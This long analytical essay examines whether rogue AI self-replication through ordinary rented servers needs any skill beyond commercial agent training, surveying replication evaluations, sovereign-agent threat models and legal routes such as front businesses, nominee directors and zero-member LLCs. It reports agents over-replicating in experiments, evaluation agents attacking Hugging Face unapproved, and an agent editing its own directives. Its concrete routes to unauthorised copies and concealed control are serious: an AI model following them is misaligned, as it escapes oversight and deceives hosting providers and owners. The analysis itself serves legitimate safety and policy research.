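# AI replication through legitimate accounts: does it need any skill that ordinary AI agents lack?

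## What AI replication is and which skills it is said to need

AI replication happens when an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, sets up another working copy of itself. It matters for safety mainly because stopping one copy leaves the others running. Most descriptions of replication involve an agent that breaks into computers or hides from the people looking for it. An agent might also replicate openly, by renting a server through an ordinary account and paying the bill every month. Companies already sell agents that rent servers and install software for their customers, so replication without permission may not require any additional skill.

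### Models, scaffolds and servers

A large language model is stored as a very big file of numbers, called weights, whose values are set in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. By itself, a model only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, a developer adds a scaffold, which some papers call a "harness". This software passes the model's output to tools such as a command line or a web browser, returns the results to the model, and repeats the cycle. The scaffold also includes the instructions and memory files that give the agent its task and history.

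All this has to run on some computer. Few people own a machine that can run a large model, so most rent a server from a cloud hosting company by the hour or the month. A customer can order one with a typed command as easily as on a web page, so an agent can too.

Developers commonly give access to their models in one of two ways. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends text and receives text back, and the customer pays by the amount. Developers of open-weight models, such as many of Alibaba's Qwen models, publish the weights for anyone to download.

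### Copying the weights and copying the scaffold

The more demanding kind of replication copies the whole system. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, define it as an AI system creating "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functions. The copy has to answer requests and keep working if the original stops, so moving the files is not enough. Pan and colleagues therefore tested open-weight models. An agent that reaches a closed model through an API can duplicate its own software, but the original and the duplicate both fail when the developer turns off the server that runs the model.

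Scaffold-only replication leaves that dependence in place. It drew attention in early 2026, when the open-source agent framework OpenClaw became very popular, and by March people were calling it "personality self-replication". A handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another, and the rest of the framework is free to download. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill about a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. Some developers also guard their weights against copying, whereas the text files are stored wherever the agent runs.

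Suppose an owner tells her agent to set up a second instance of itself overnight. The agent uses her hosting account to rent a server, installs the framework, copies its text files across and starts the program. Every step is routine system administration. An agent that did this without being told to would use the same commands.

A scaffold-only copy still rents its model, so it needs an account with the model's developer and a source of money. An agent that earned the money itself would be close to what some researchers call a self-sovereign agent. If the developer closes the account, the agent might move to another company's model, since most frameworks work with several, but it may behave rather differently with the new model even though its files are the same.

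It might also run its scaffold on downloaded open weights, which removes the developer's veto but requires a much more expensive server. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in a laboratory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, they had agents break into deliberately vulnerable test machines and install a working AI system there. Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves. Obtaining the weights of an open-weight model can be as easy as downloading them. In a minority of the successful runs, the agent noticed that the weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, instead of transferring them from its own machine.

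### What makes a copy rogue

"Rogue" often suggests crime or hiding. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, set out a threat model of "rogue replication" in 2024, which Air and colleagues summarise as agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Under a narrower definition, which leaves more questions open, an agent is rogue when it acts without authorisation from any person or body entitled to give it.

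That definition does not depend on whether an agent breaks the law, does harm or hides what it is doing. Suppose an agent's owner dies and the agent uses money left in its account to rent a second server, starts a copy and goes on translating documents for customers who know what it is. The agent is rogue because nobody entitled to approve the copy has done so, even though it conceals nothing and its customers are happy. A spammer who runs fifty agents on servers in his own name does harm and probably breaks the law, but he ordered the copies himself, so the agents are not rogue and he is responsible for the harm.

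*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents by law, makes a similar distinction. It would require whoever deploys an agent to set a replication policy in advance, because agents copy themselves too fast for anyone to decide case by case. Every new agent would also have to be registered when it is created. A copy made outside that structure "stands outside every legal loop", however well it behaves. The rules could still make a responsible legal person liable for what the copy does.

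Ordinary software routinely copies itself with permission. When a shop's website gets busy, the firm's hosting software starts extra copies of the site, then stops them when traffic falls. An engineer has set the rule for when this happens and usually a limit on the number of copies, and the firm pays for the servers.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes two experiments near this border. Both used Kubernetes, software that many companies use to start and stop copies of their programs. In the first, the agent had to keep an AI service responsive as demand changed, with no instruction to replicate. Some models added far more copies than they needed, while others kept to the limits. In the second, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the agent's own service to save resources, and the agent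 was instructed to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service available. Of 21 model configurations, 18 launched at least one extra copy in some of their runs. Seven succeeded at least once in setting up a separate deployment that the process could not shut down.

Most of this behavior is hard to call rogue, because the operator had asked for uninterrupted service and an engineer would first try starting another copy. The excess copying is easier to fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash went above three copies in 80% of its runs, while it completed the move to a separate deployment in only 20%. But a fourth or tenth copy is wrong because it exceeds a limit that somebody set or should have set, and making it takes the same technique as making the first.

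### How replication became a list of skills

The first widely reported test was of GPT-4, in March 2023. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model was "ineffective" at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. These experiments were preliminary. The model had no training for the task, and ARC had not yet tested the final version.

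The same team (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) then turned the broad worry into separate tasks in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, make copies of itself and cope with new obstacles. They did not require the agent to steal its own weights. They built four simple agents and tested them on 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

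Another list from that year, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), mixes honest and criminal methods. Under "self-proliferation", it includes breaking out of the local environment, exploiting gaps in monitoring, and stealing code and weights. It also includes earning revenue, using it to buy cloud computing, and running many other AI systems. Its two examples of revenue are crowdwork and ransomware. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) also includes an agent that pays for its computing "via work or theft". An agent that supports itself only through honest work would fit both lists, though neither singles it out.

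Developers adopted the approach in their own testing. Google's *Gemini* (2023) report cites the ARC Evals work and says that Gemini agents were not close to succeeding on most such tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a score of 0% over 100 trials, though the model completed some sub-steps. In one of those tasks, the model had a working account with Microsoft's cloud service and had to load an open-source language model and make it available to other programs, which a cloud engineer might do as part of their ordinary work.

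These tests had the agent install a stand-in instead of copying the model that was driving it. According to a comparison by Pan and colleagues, METR's task used GPT-J, a small open model, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind used another, Mistral-7B. Pan and colleagues had the agent copy its own model in four stages: gain access to a second machine, transfer the code and weights, start the model, and start the agent. They reported success for 11 of 32 systems, and the best system succeeded in seven of ten trials. But the stage they labelled "resource acquisition" also used a stand-in, because the agent presented login credentials that the researchers had already given it and did not have to earn or pay anything.

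Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on models released up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They found two studies of autonomous replication with opposite results, and graded the evidence "speculative". Models have improved a lot since then. In break-in experiments by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, left a working AI system on the target in 6% of the runs that it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, did so in 81%, though the targets were easy and had no defences.

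The list itself has changed less. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, name making money, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to changed circumstances or security measures. RepliBench, a 2025 test suite from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds getting hold of the weights. Put together, they look much like the operating manual of a small online business:

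| Item on the list | Commercial counterpart |
|---|---|
| Getting money | Freelance work, online sales, invoicing |
| Getting compute | Renting a server from a cloud host |
| Obtaining weights, or access to a model | Downloading an open model, or buying API access |
| Installing a copy | Routine software deployment |
| Keeping it running | Automatic restarts, backups, paying on time |
| Adapting to obstacles | Debugging, changing supplier |

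### The skills that seem to be left over

Since many of the listed skills are already sold commercially, people tend to distinguish rogue replication by persistence, stealth and the evasion of shutdown. Liu and colleagues place evading detection, concealing copies and spreading without authorisation at "a more concerning level" than plain copying. In 2025, Grey and Segerie thought the remaining gaps were identity checks, durable deployments and realistic security measures. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, uses separate scales for copying and persistence, and gives stealth its own weight in the score.

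It is less clear how far these choices reflect a real difference in skill, because there is no agreed list to check them against. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of what models tend to do under pressure, found no well-established taxonomy of self-proliferation and built one from the survival strategies of living organisms. Some of the apparent difference comes from how researchers define their terms. On SOCK's persistence scale, the lowest level above none is a hidden process or a background service. The next is a program that restarts on a schedule, which system administrators routinely set up with the operating system's own tools. Air and colleagues go further and write that an agent must hack a target to count as capable of self-replication. That definition suits their experiment, but it excludes any agent that rents the target.

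A replicator that pays openly seems to need none of these extra skills. The hosting provider keeps the copy running because the replicator is paying for that service. The replicator doesn't need to hide from the provider, which accepts the arrangement, or escape a shutdown, since nobody is attempting one.

Much depends on that last condition. A hosting company may want to know who its customer is, and a developer that learns of an unauthorised copy may cut it off. The open replicator must then either stop or do something that paying its bills did not prepare it for. The question is whether every successful route to rogue replication requires, at that point or earlier, a skill that ordinary commercial training does not supply. If no such skill exists, a rogue replicator differs from a commercial agent only in its goal, who has authorised it and whether anyone supervises it.

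## What would make a skill specific to rogue replication

An agent might set up an unauthorised copy by breaking into a server, but hacking is a requirement for rogue replication only if there is no other way to do it. Deciding whether a skill is required takes an exact definition, and the one below uses the term "residual" for such a skill. Both the term and the definition are this reference's own.

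### A definition

The definition uses four terms.

- A route, s, is a series of steps that takes an agent from its starting position to a running rogue copy.
- The environment, E, is everything outside the agent that affects whether those steps work. It includes hosting companies and their identity checks, the people looking for unauthorised copies, and whatever money or accounts the agent has at the start.
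- R(s,E) is the set of skills that an agent needs in order to follow route s in environment E.
- C is the set of skills that commercial training supplies.

A skill is residual in E if every successful route requires it and it lies outside C. If the successful routes are s₁, s₂ and so on, the residual skills are

(R(s₁,E) ∩ R(s₂,E) ∩ …) − C

or in words, the skills that all the successful routes share, minus those that commercial training supplies.

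A single successful route that requires only skills in C is therefore enough to show that no such skill exists. Any skill that every route requires must be one that this route requires, so it is in C. Showing that such a skill exists is much harder, because the claim covers every route that works, including those nobody has tried.

This simplified case has three routes. It assumes that commercial training teaches AI agents how to administer servers and do paid work, but not how to deceive or hack.

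| Route | Skills required |
|---|---|
| Rent a server openly | Server administration, paid work |
| Rent through a front business | Server administration, paid work, deception |
| Break into a server | Server administration, hacking |

The only skill that all the routes share is server administration, which is in C, so no skill is residual. Now suppose every hosting company starts to require proof of identity that the agent cannot honestly give, so the open route stops working. The remaining routes still share only server administration, so there is still no residual skill. But an agent with only its commercial training can no longer replicate, because it would need to be able to either deceive or hack.

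A finding of "no residual skill" therefore doesn't show that an ordinary commercial agent could replicate without permission. That requires showing that a whole route lies inside C. Whether the open route is available also affects what a developer could learn by testing for both deception and hacking. If that route is closed, an agent with neither skill would be stuck, but if it is available, an agent could fail both tests and still replicate.

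The answer also depends on how broadly we define C. Here it covers whatever a model can do as a result of commercial training, including abilities nobody intended. In *On the Loose*, a Hyperdimensional essay on agents that pay for their own computing, Dean Ball similarly argues that some of the traits such an agent needs are useful to paying customers, and that others are probably "unavoidable byproducts" of making models more intelligent and better at long tasks. A model that has learned to negotiate, for example, has probably learned something about misleading people. If so, some skills that look sinister may already be in C.

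The way a skill is described can also unfairly determine whether it falls inside C. No company trains its agents in "renting a server without permission", so a skill described that way is outside C by default. A fair description should leave out authorisation, and the test should be whether an authorised agent following the same steps would need the same abilities. Very broad descriptions cause the opposite problem, since "using a computer" would put hacking inside C along with everything else.

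*Self-Sovereign Agent*, a 2026 paper on systems that buy their own computing and services, describes agents that might keep running after their operators lose interest or disappear. This would make it doubtful whether anyone still authorises such an agent to copy itself, but it would not change the agent's abilities.

Finally, the definition must require that at least one route works. Otherwise, in an environment where no route succeeds, every skill would trivially count as required by all the successful routes.

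### Status, resources, propensity and odds

Descriptions of what a rogue replicator would need often mix skills with other requirements, such as legal status. An agent may know how to fill in the forms for a business bank account and still be unable to open one, because the bank deals only with legal persons. Training could not give the agent legal status, but the agent could borrow somebody else's or lie about its own. Lying well is a skill, so a rule about legal status can create a need for a skill even though legal status is not a skill.

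Resources are easier to confuse with skills, because they can make an agent look more capable than it is. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) argue that agents on decentralised infrastructure, where no single company controls the machines or the money, can persist and control resources in a way that other people cannot override. They argue that this property is "inherited from the infrastructures". An agent moved to an ordinary cloud account loses that protection, even though its skills are unchanged.

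ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, an opinion article in the trade press, extends this argument. It lists four requirements for a self-sovereign agent: earning revenue, holding the money in a wallet whose keys the agent possesses, buying computing, and replicating. The article argues that all four "can be bought today", so procurement, not research, separates a misbehaving agent from a self-sovereign one. This is convincing for wallets and servers. It is less convincing for earning revenue, because a buyer can get a model that is good at paid work but cannot buy the customers. The article is also describing purchases by "people with signing authority". An agent whose employer buys it all four has a sponsor, meaning a person or organisation that supplies its accounts or money and can withdraw them. A rogue agent would have to make the purchases itself.

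Propensity is what a system tends to do when it could do otherwise. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's evaluation agents attacked the company Hugging Face without any human's approval. According to ITWeb, which draws on reports by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood Research, the agents knew that the attack fell outside their brief. Some acknowledged this and joined in anyway, and a few refused. The refusals don't show what those agents were able to do. As Ball points out in Hyperdimensional, the attackers did not copy their weights or look for replacement computing, which would have been sensible steps for agents trying to survive a shutdown. They may have been unable to, but it's at least as likely that their task gave them no reason to try.

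A skill can also improve an agent's chances without being necessary. Suppose, for illustration, that an openly rented copy has a 1% chance of lasting a year and a copy behind a convincing front business has a 30% chance. Deception is not necessary here, since some copies last without it, but a developer would still want to know whether a model was good at it. The difference matters less when there are many attempts. If 1,000 agents each made one open copy, about ten copies would still be running after a year, and if the attempts were independent, the chance that none survived would be less than one in 20,000. They probably would not be, because a hosting company that learned to recognise one such customer might soon recognise the rest.

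"Successful" needs a minimum probability, and "lasting" a minimum period. Any figures will be a little arbitrary. A copy that runs for an afternoon is clearly too short-lived to matter, and a route that works once in a million attempts would matter only if agents tried it on an enormous scale.

### What the published lists require

The most detailed recent list comes from *Sovereign Agents*, a report by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It is separate from Hu and Rong's paper of the same title. CNAS published it in autumn 2026, and the summary on CNAS's *Reports* page begins with that summer's disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations.

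*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post by an AI agent that measures itself against the CNAS report, describes the report's categories. "Persistent" and "sovereign" agents both operate outside human control, but a persistent agent has a fixed goal that it could finish, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. The report lists seven capabilities, of which two make up minimal sovereignty and all seven make up expanded sovereignty. The right-hand column below, which is not from CNAS, sorts each item using the distinctions above.

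| CNAS capability | Form of sovereignty | What it mainly involves |
|---|---|---|
| Sustain hosting | Minimal | Skill in administration, plus money or an account |
| Evolve directives | Minimal | Mostly a change of goal |
| Acquire resources | Expanded | Skill in earning, plus legal status for some accounts |
| Grow a distributed population | Expanded | Skill in deployment, plus more money |
| Coordinate agents | Expanded | Skill that companies want for teams of agents |
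| Resist shutdown | Expanded | Skill, propensity and protective infrastructure |
| Self-improve | Expanded | Skill in AI development, plus computing |

Resisting shutdown looks like the best candidate for a skill specific to rogue replication, because it is the only skill listed that a paying customer would not normally want an agent to use against the people in charge of it. But the CNAS scheme does not include it in minimal sovereignty, so under that scheme an agent can be outside human control and pursuing its own survival without being able to resist anyone who tries to stop it.

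Other lists treat shutdown differently. METR (2024) includes evading shutdown in its definition of autonomous replication and adaptation. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), a report on AI agents that could carry out cyber operations on their own, has categories for evading detection and shutdown and for adaptation and capability improvement. The four properties that Ball takes from the research on self-sovereign agents are operational independence, resource autonomy, distributed presence and adaptive capability. These do not explicitly include evasion, though an agent spread over several hosting companies would be harder to stop.

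Much of this disagreement arises because authors have different kinds of agent in mind. Defenders will be looking for an agent that attacks computer networks from the start, so a list of skills for such agents includes evasion, whereas an agent that sells services may never encounter anyone who wants to shut it down. Neither kind of list shows which skills every successful route requires. An author may list a skill because it is part of their definition, or because the most dangerous agents would have it, and in either case another agent might manage without it.

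Minimal sovereignty also differs somewhat from rogue replication. An agent that kept its own hosting going for years could be sovereign without ever making a copy. An agent that made an unauthorised copy of itself to finish one large translation job would be rogue, but because its goal was fixed, it would be persistent in CNAS's terms, not sovereign. To replicate, it would need to sustain hosting and set up at least one more copy, but it would not need to evolve its directives.

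### Is "evolving directives" a skill?

Hermes explains the phrase as "quietly re-aiming your own goals" and admits to having done this itself. That week it had edited its own job description, adding a recovery procedure to the program that supervises it, because it had been skimping on its work. The edit was a small system administration task. Most agents' directives are in a text file, which any agent that can edit files can change. Writing better instructions for itself takes judgement, but commercial training encourages this too, because companies want agents that revise their plans and keep useful notes.

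The more worrying change is in the agent's goal, from doing a job to staying in existence. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a Romanian news article on the CNAS report, gives three ways this might happen: someone tells the agent to survive, someone gives it a task so long or so hard that it never ends, or the agent concludes that staying in existence is the best way to carry out its mission.

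In the first two cases a person supplies the goal, so the agent doesn't have to redirect itself. In the third, the agent keeps its original goal and works out that it can't finish if someone switches it off. That takes some ordinary planning ability. An agent whose server lease will expire before its job is done has to make the same inference to ask for an extension. Whether it asks or extends the lease itself depends on its propensities and what it is authorised to do.

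On a stronger reading, evolving directives is a skill. An agent that ran for years would outlast many of its tasks, and would have to keep choosing sensible new ones without losing track of what it was doing or wasting money. Current commercial training might not teach much of this, since most customers give an agent a task and expect it to finish. But a company that wanted an agent to run a business indefinitely would need something similar, so the skill could enter C before long. Even if it never did, it would not be residual, because the translation agent has one fixed goal and replicates without the skill.

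### The argument

The case against any residual skill can now be set out in five steps:

1. There is an open route to rogue replication, on which the agent uses ordinary accounts and payments and does not try to hide the activity.
2. Commercial training supplies every skill that this route requires.
3. The route is enough for lasting replication.
4. Therefore no skill is residual.
5. Therefore regulators who want to prevent rogue replication must look to intent and oversight.

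Identity checks are the main difficulty for the first step. A hosting company that runs a know-your-customer check (verifying who a customer is) asks for the name of a person or firm, and a rogue agent cannot truthfully name one that has agreed to be responsible for the copy. If the agent invents a business, or poses as an owner without that owner's knowledge, its replication is disguised rather than open. So an agent may be able to replicate openly only if the hosting company doesn't check identity or the agent can already use somebody's account.

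Commercial training might supply each skill separately and still leave an agent unable to combine them for as long as rogue replication requires. An agent working in a company can ask its user for help when it gets stuck, and the user may notice when it has misunderstood something. A rogue agent might have to go for months without such help, and a small error in its accounts or backups could end its operation. Recovering from its own mistakes unaided may well count as a separate skill. But employers want this skill too, because an agent that needs less supervision is cheaper to use, so any gap may close as commercial agents improve.

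The claim that legitimate accounts are enough for lasting replication seems the most vulnerable of the three premises. A copy that operates openly is the easiest kind to find, and a hosting company can end it by closing its account. If somebody eventually tries to stop every unauthorised copy, any copy that lasts will need a way to survive takedowns, and the ability to resist or escape them might be specific to rogue replication after all. But the copy may only need to open an account with another company, as ordinary businesses do when a supplier lets them down.

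If those three premises hold, the fourth step follows from the definition, but a critic can still dispute its importance. Requiring a skill to be necessary on every route is a very strict test, and hacking or deception could fail it even if they accounted for most of the copies that survive. The conclusion also applies to only one environment, so it could become false if hosting companies changed their checks.

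The last step goes further than the others because it concerns what regulators ought to do. They could accept that no skill is specific to rogue replication and still control other things, for instance by making it harder to open an account or move money without a responsible person. They might also prefer to keep testing skills, because a developer can measure those before releasing a model, whereas intent is hard to observe and a breach of authorisation can be detected only once an agent commits it.

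Some official guidance already depends on authorisation. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that three US agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026. These define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. The article adds that an account may have permission to use a tool in ways the agent's task does not authorise. For example, a purchasing agent may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. An unauthorised copy on a properly rented server would fit the definition, whatever skills it took to make. But the definition helps mainly with recognising and reporting incidents, and a regulator who wanted to prevent them would still have to decide which agents to watch.

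## Open accounts, front businesses and hidden activity

An agent can use the open route only if it can become a hosting company's customer without lying about who it is. A front business trades openly, but that doesn't by itself show that an agent using one replicates "without stealth". The phrase conflates three questions: whether the provider can see the activity, whether the provider has a true description of its customer, and whether anyone entitled to authorise the copy has done so.

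Activity can be hidden or deceptive and still be authorised. When a bank hires a security firm to break into its network without warning the staff, the activity is hidden from the staff but authorised by the bank. A spammer who orders his agents to rent servers under false names has also authorised the rentals, although he has misled the hosting company.

Replication is open when the provider can see it and has a true description of the customer. It is disguised when the provider can see it but the description is false, and hidden when the provider cannot see it. Whether the copy is rogue depends only on whether it was authorised.

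| Case | Can the provider see the activity? | Is the description of the customer true? | Does the copy have authorisation? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent rents a server and says that it is an AI acting alone | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| An agent uses its owner's account beyond its instructions | Yes | Yes, unless the agent poses as the owner | No | Open or disguised |
| A company rents the server, and its human director knows that an AI runs the business | Yes | Yes | Only if the director is entitled to give it | Open |
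| A company rents the server, and its director is deceived or invented | Yes | No | No | Disguised |
| An agent secretly uses somebody else's server | No | The provider has no such customer | No | Hidden |

An agent that uses its owner's account doesn't have to pass an identity check, because the owner did that when she opened the account. The hosting company has the right name and card number, and little reason to ask who typed the command. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority to act, or who is responsible.

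Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a hypothetical failure in *How to Count AIs*. In 2030, a user taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up his internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The user approved a faster connection and would probably have approved the copies, but he never approved using the contractor's network.

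Replication through the owner's account is no longer open if the hosting company emails her to confirm an order and the agent, which can read her email, replies in her name. The agent is now disguising the replication, though the server and the software are the same as before.

An agent that admits to being an AI may still find people willing to deal with it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* gives the example of Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. But Truth Terminal had a developer behind it, and an agent with nobody behind it would have trouble signing a contract.

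### What a legal person supplies

A legal person is anyone or anything that can have rights and duties in law. Human beings and companies are both legal persons. A company can own property, sign contracts, open a bank account and sue a supplier.

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) is a law review article about companies with no human controllers. LoPucki argues that a program without a legal identity could encrypt people's files and collect a ransom in bitcoin, but could not then lease a building, open a bank account or go to court to enforce its rights. It would have to stay in the criminal underworld, where business is riskier and less efficient.

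An AI agent cannot hold these rights directly because software is itself property. It also cannot simply appoint a human representative, because according to Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, both the principal, who gives the instructions, and the agent, who carries them out, must be persons.

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, as reported in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A bill before the Ohio General Assembly would void any appointment of an AI system as a company's officer, director or manager. The Missouri Senate's *SB 1474* would also stop AI systems from owning financial accounts and digital assets.

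These measures mostly affect honest agents. If an AI openly names itself as a company's director, the Ohio bill would void the appointment, but a company that falsely names a human director has no AI appointment to void. The bans also sit oddly with other laws in the same states. According to *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, an online essay, Utah and Tennessee both offer a type of company that smart contracts can manage. (A smart contract is a program that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically.)

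Legal status may not matter much for renting a server. Even if a court would not enforce the contract, the agent has a working server as long as it pays and the provider honors the agreement. If the provider took the money and closed the account, the agent could not sue, but if it paid monthly, it would lose only a month's rent. Banks are a bigger obstacle because they must verify their customers' identities. Cryptocurrency can get around the bank, but *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that an agent with plenty of money may still depend on one account tied to somebody's identity.

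### How much deception a front business needs

A front business operates openly, with a name, a website, invoices and an entry in a public register, so it leaves an investigator much more to examine than a hidden program does. But it usually misstates who controls it. LoPucki expects software to use companies this way, to trade without revealing what it is. Someone searching for unauthorised copies might examine the business and see nothing wrong. A front can therefore provide some of the protection of stealth, even though the server is in plain view.

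Whether this takes a distinct skill depends on how closely anyone looks. Often nobody asks who owns a business or what software answers its email, and most businesses do not tell their hosting company. LoPucki wrote in 2018 that most American states did not collect owners' names when they registered a company, so they could not give them even to the police. Federal law now requires certain businesses to report their owners, as Arbel and colleagues note. An agent that nobody questions needs only the skills of an honest sales assistant to run the business.

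Writing a false director's name on a form takes no more ability than writing a true one. The email that orders the server may be word for word what an honest company's agent would send, and is deceptive only because the director does not exist or does not know about the order. Commercial training clearly supplies the skill these tasks need, which is ordinary business communication.

Lying gets harder when someone checks. A dishonest agent has to produce a substitute for the document an honest agent could forward, or for the phone call it could ask the director to make. It also has to guess what the other side already knows and keep its story consistent for as long as the business lasts. If it has made copies, they all have to tell the same story.

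Sustained deception is probably the only part of running a front business that should count as a separate skill. Companies want agents to have some of the abilities it requires, such as staying in character, remembering what a customer has heard and anticipating objections, but an agent might be good at all of these and still fail under scrutiny.

An agent needs less skill at deception if it can use a real company. LoPucki argues that a fake human identity "could never be safe from discovery", partly because business contacts expect to meet the same individual again. A company can send a different representative each time without anyone finding it strange, so a less capable agent may be able to manage the lies that are still needed.

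### Could software control a company by itself?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that an agent might not need to pretend that a human is in charge. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) bases this argument on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of business. An LLC's owners are called "members", and a private operating agreement sets its internal rules. The agreement can commit the company to do whatever a piece of software decides. If the founder then leaves, the company has no members but the agreement still applies. The software is not a legal person, but it can use the company to own property and sign contracts.

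Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change, because the statute does not include it in its list of rules that nobody can waive.

His example is a network of vending machines. The software would pay people to install and fill them, and might undercut its rivals because it had no owners expecting a profit. It would not have to be very intelligent, but it would need some way of hiring a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default.

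Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, replies that courts would not tolerate such a company. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so in his view a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern (2019) answers in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that a definition cannot override the statute's operative rules, and that the New York statute itself allows for periods without members. He adds that only one state would have to accept his reading, because other states apply the law of the state where a company is registered to its internal affairs.

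Bayern seems right about the definitions. But a rule that gives a company 90 days to find a new member suggests that its drafters expected the company to find one, and a judge who disliked the idea of a company with no members could use that against Bayern's reading.

LoPucki also doubts Bayern's reading of the statutes, but he thinks other arrangements would have the same result. He extends the argument to corporations, a more formal type of company. The law article *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* takes the usual view that a corporation's managers must be human. LoPucki tested that view by forming a Delaware corporation with no board of directors, and the state granted its charter.

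Bayern and LoPucki disagree more sharply about whether this matters. Bayern sees little danger, because software can already do nearly as much "with a single willing collaborator" who is a legal person. LoPucki replies that a collaborator makes a big difference, because the government can threaten a human with prison and most people would refuse to go along with something monstrous.

LoPucki also argues that a human collaborator makes replication harder. Software can copy itself and have each copy run a new company. A person would have to recruit someone to run each company, which is slow and risky, or run them all himself, in which case a court might treat them as one company.

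To show the value of copies, LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban software-controlled companies. If software had a company in each, one would survive on average. But if the ten decisions were independent, there would be a 35% chance that all ten jurisdictions adopted the ban, and the chance would be higher if governments copied one another.

Bayern's argument is of limited help to a rogue agent, because somebody has to set up the company for the software on purpose. An agent that starts this way is authorised from the start, and the company's founder may have approved copies in advance. The founder may also remain responsible after leaving, since Bayern thinks that a designer who negligently set a dangerous system going would probably still be liable.

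Because the company is a legal person and the agent makes its decisions, the agent could formally authorise its own copies. Authorisation would then be worthless as a safeguard, which is a good reason to require that it come from someone other than the agent. Under that rule, a copy made years later for a purpose the founder never considered could be rogue even if the company's paperwork was in order.

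Arbel and colleagues propose a type of company, the "algorithmic corporation", that would avoid this problem. AIs would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it, and each of its actions would carry a secure digital certificate. An agent could then disclose that it was an AI and still sign a binding contract. A rogue agent would gain little, because it would have no owner to name.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* considers a more direct solution, giving the agent itself a limited legal personality. Courts could then fine it or make it carry insurance. But the paper warns that people might use such agents as a shield, so that only the agent would have to pay for the harm done.

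### People who work for agents

An agent without legal status may be able to pay someone who has it. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs to people. It soon had more than 11,000 advertisements, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*. One agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

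According to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026), the site had hundreds of thousands of workers by March, and their tasks included verifying things in person. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions an AI-managed laundromat. Paid work may be scarcer than this suggests, though, because the reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

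Most of these errands do nothing about an agent's legal status; for example, the person who delivers the beer is not responsible for the convention. An agent gains much more from someone who signs a lease or becomes a company's director. LoPucki describes a large trade in "nominee directors", some of whom agree to do whatever their client tells them. The busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships. The law requires every director to act in the company's interests, but he finds that clients commonly control their nominees anyway. *Algorithms as Legal Entities* similarly concludes that the human representatives of an LLC that has bound itself to follow an algorithm "would exist only as formalities".

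Even a nominee director can make the company's description of itself true, if he knows that an AI gives the instructions and accepts responsibility for what the company does. If he thinks the instructions come from a foreign investor, the agent has deceived him, and the hosting provider is misled too. Many nominees might never ask who gives the instructions. The agent would then have told its director nothing false, but the replication would still be disguised if the company presented him to the hosting provider as the person in control.

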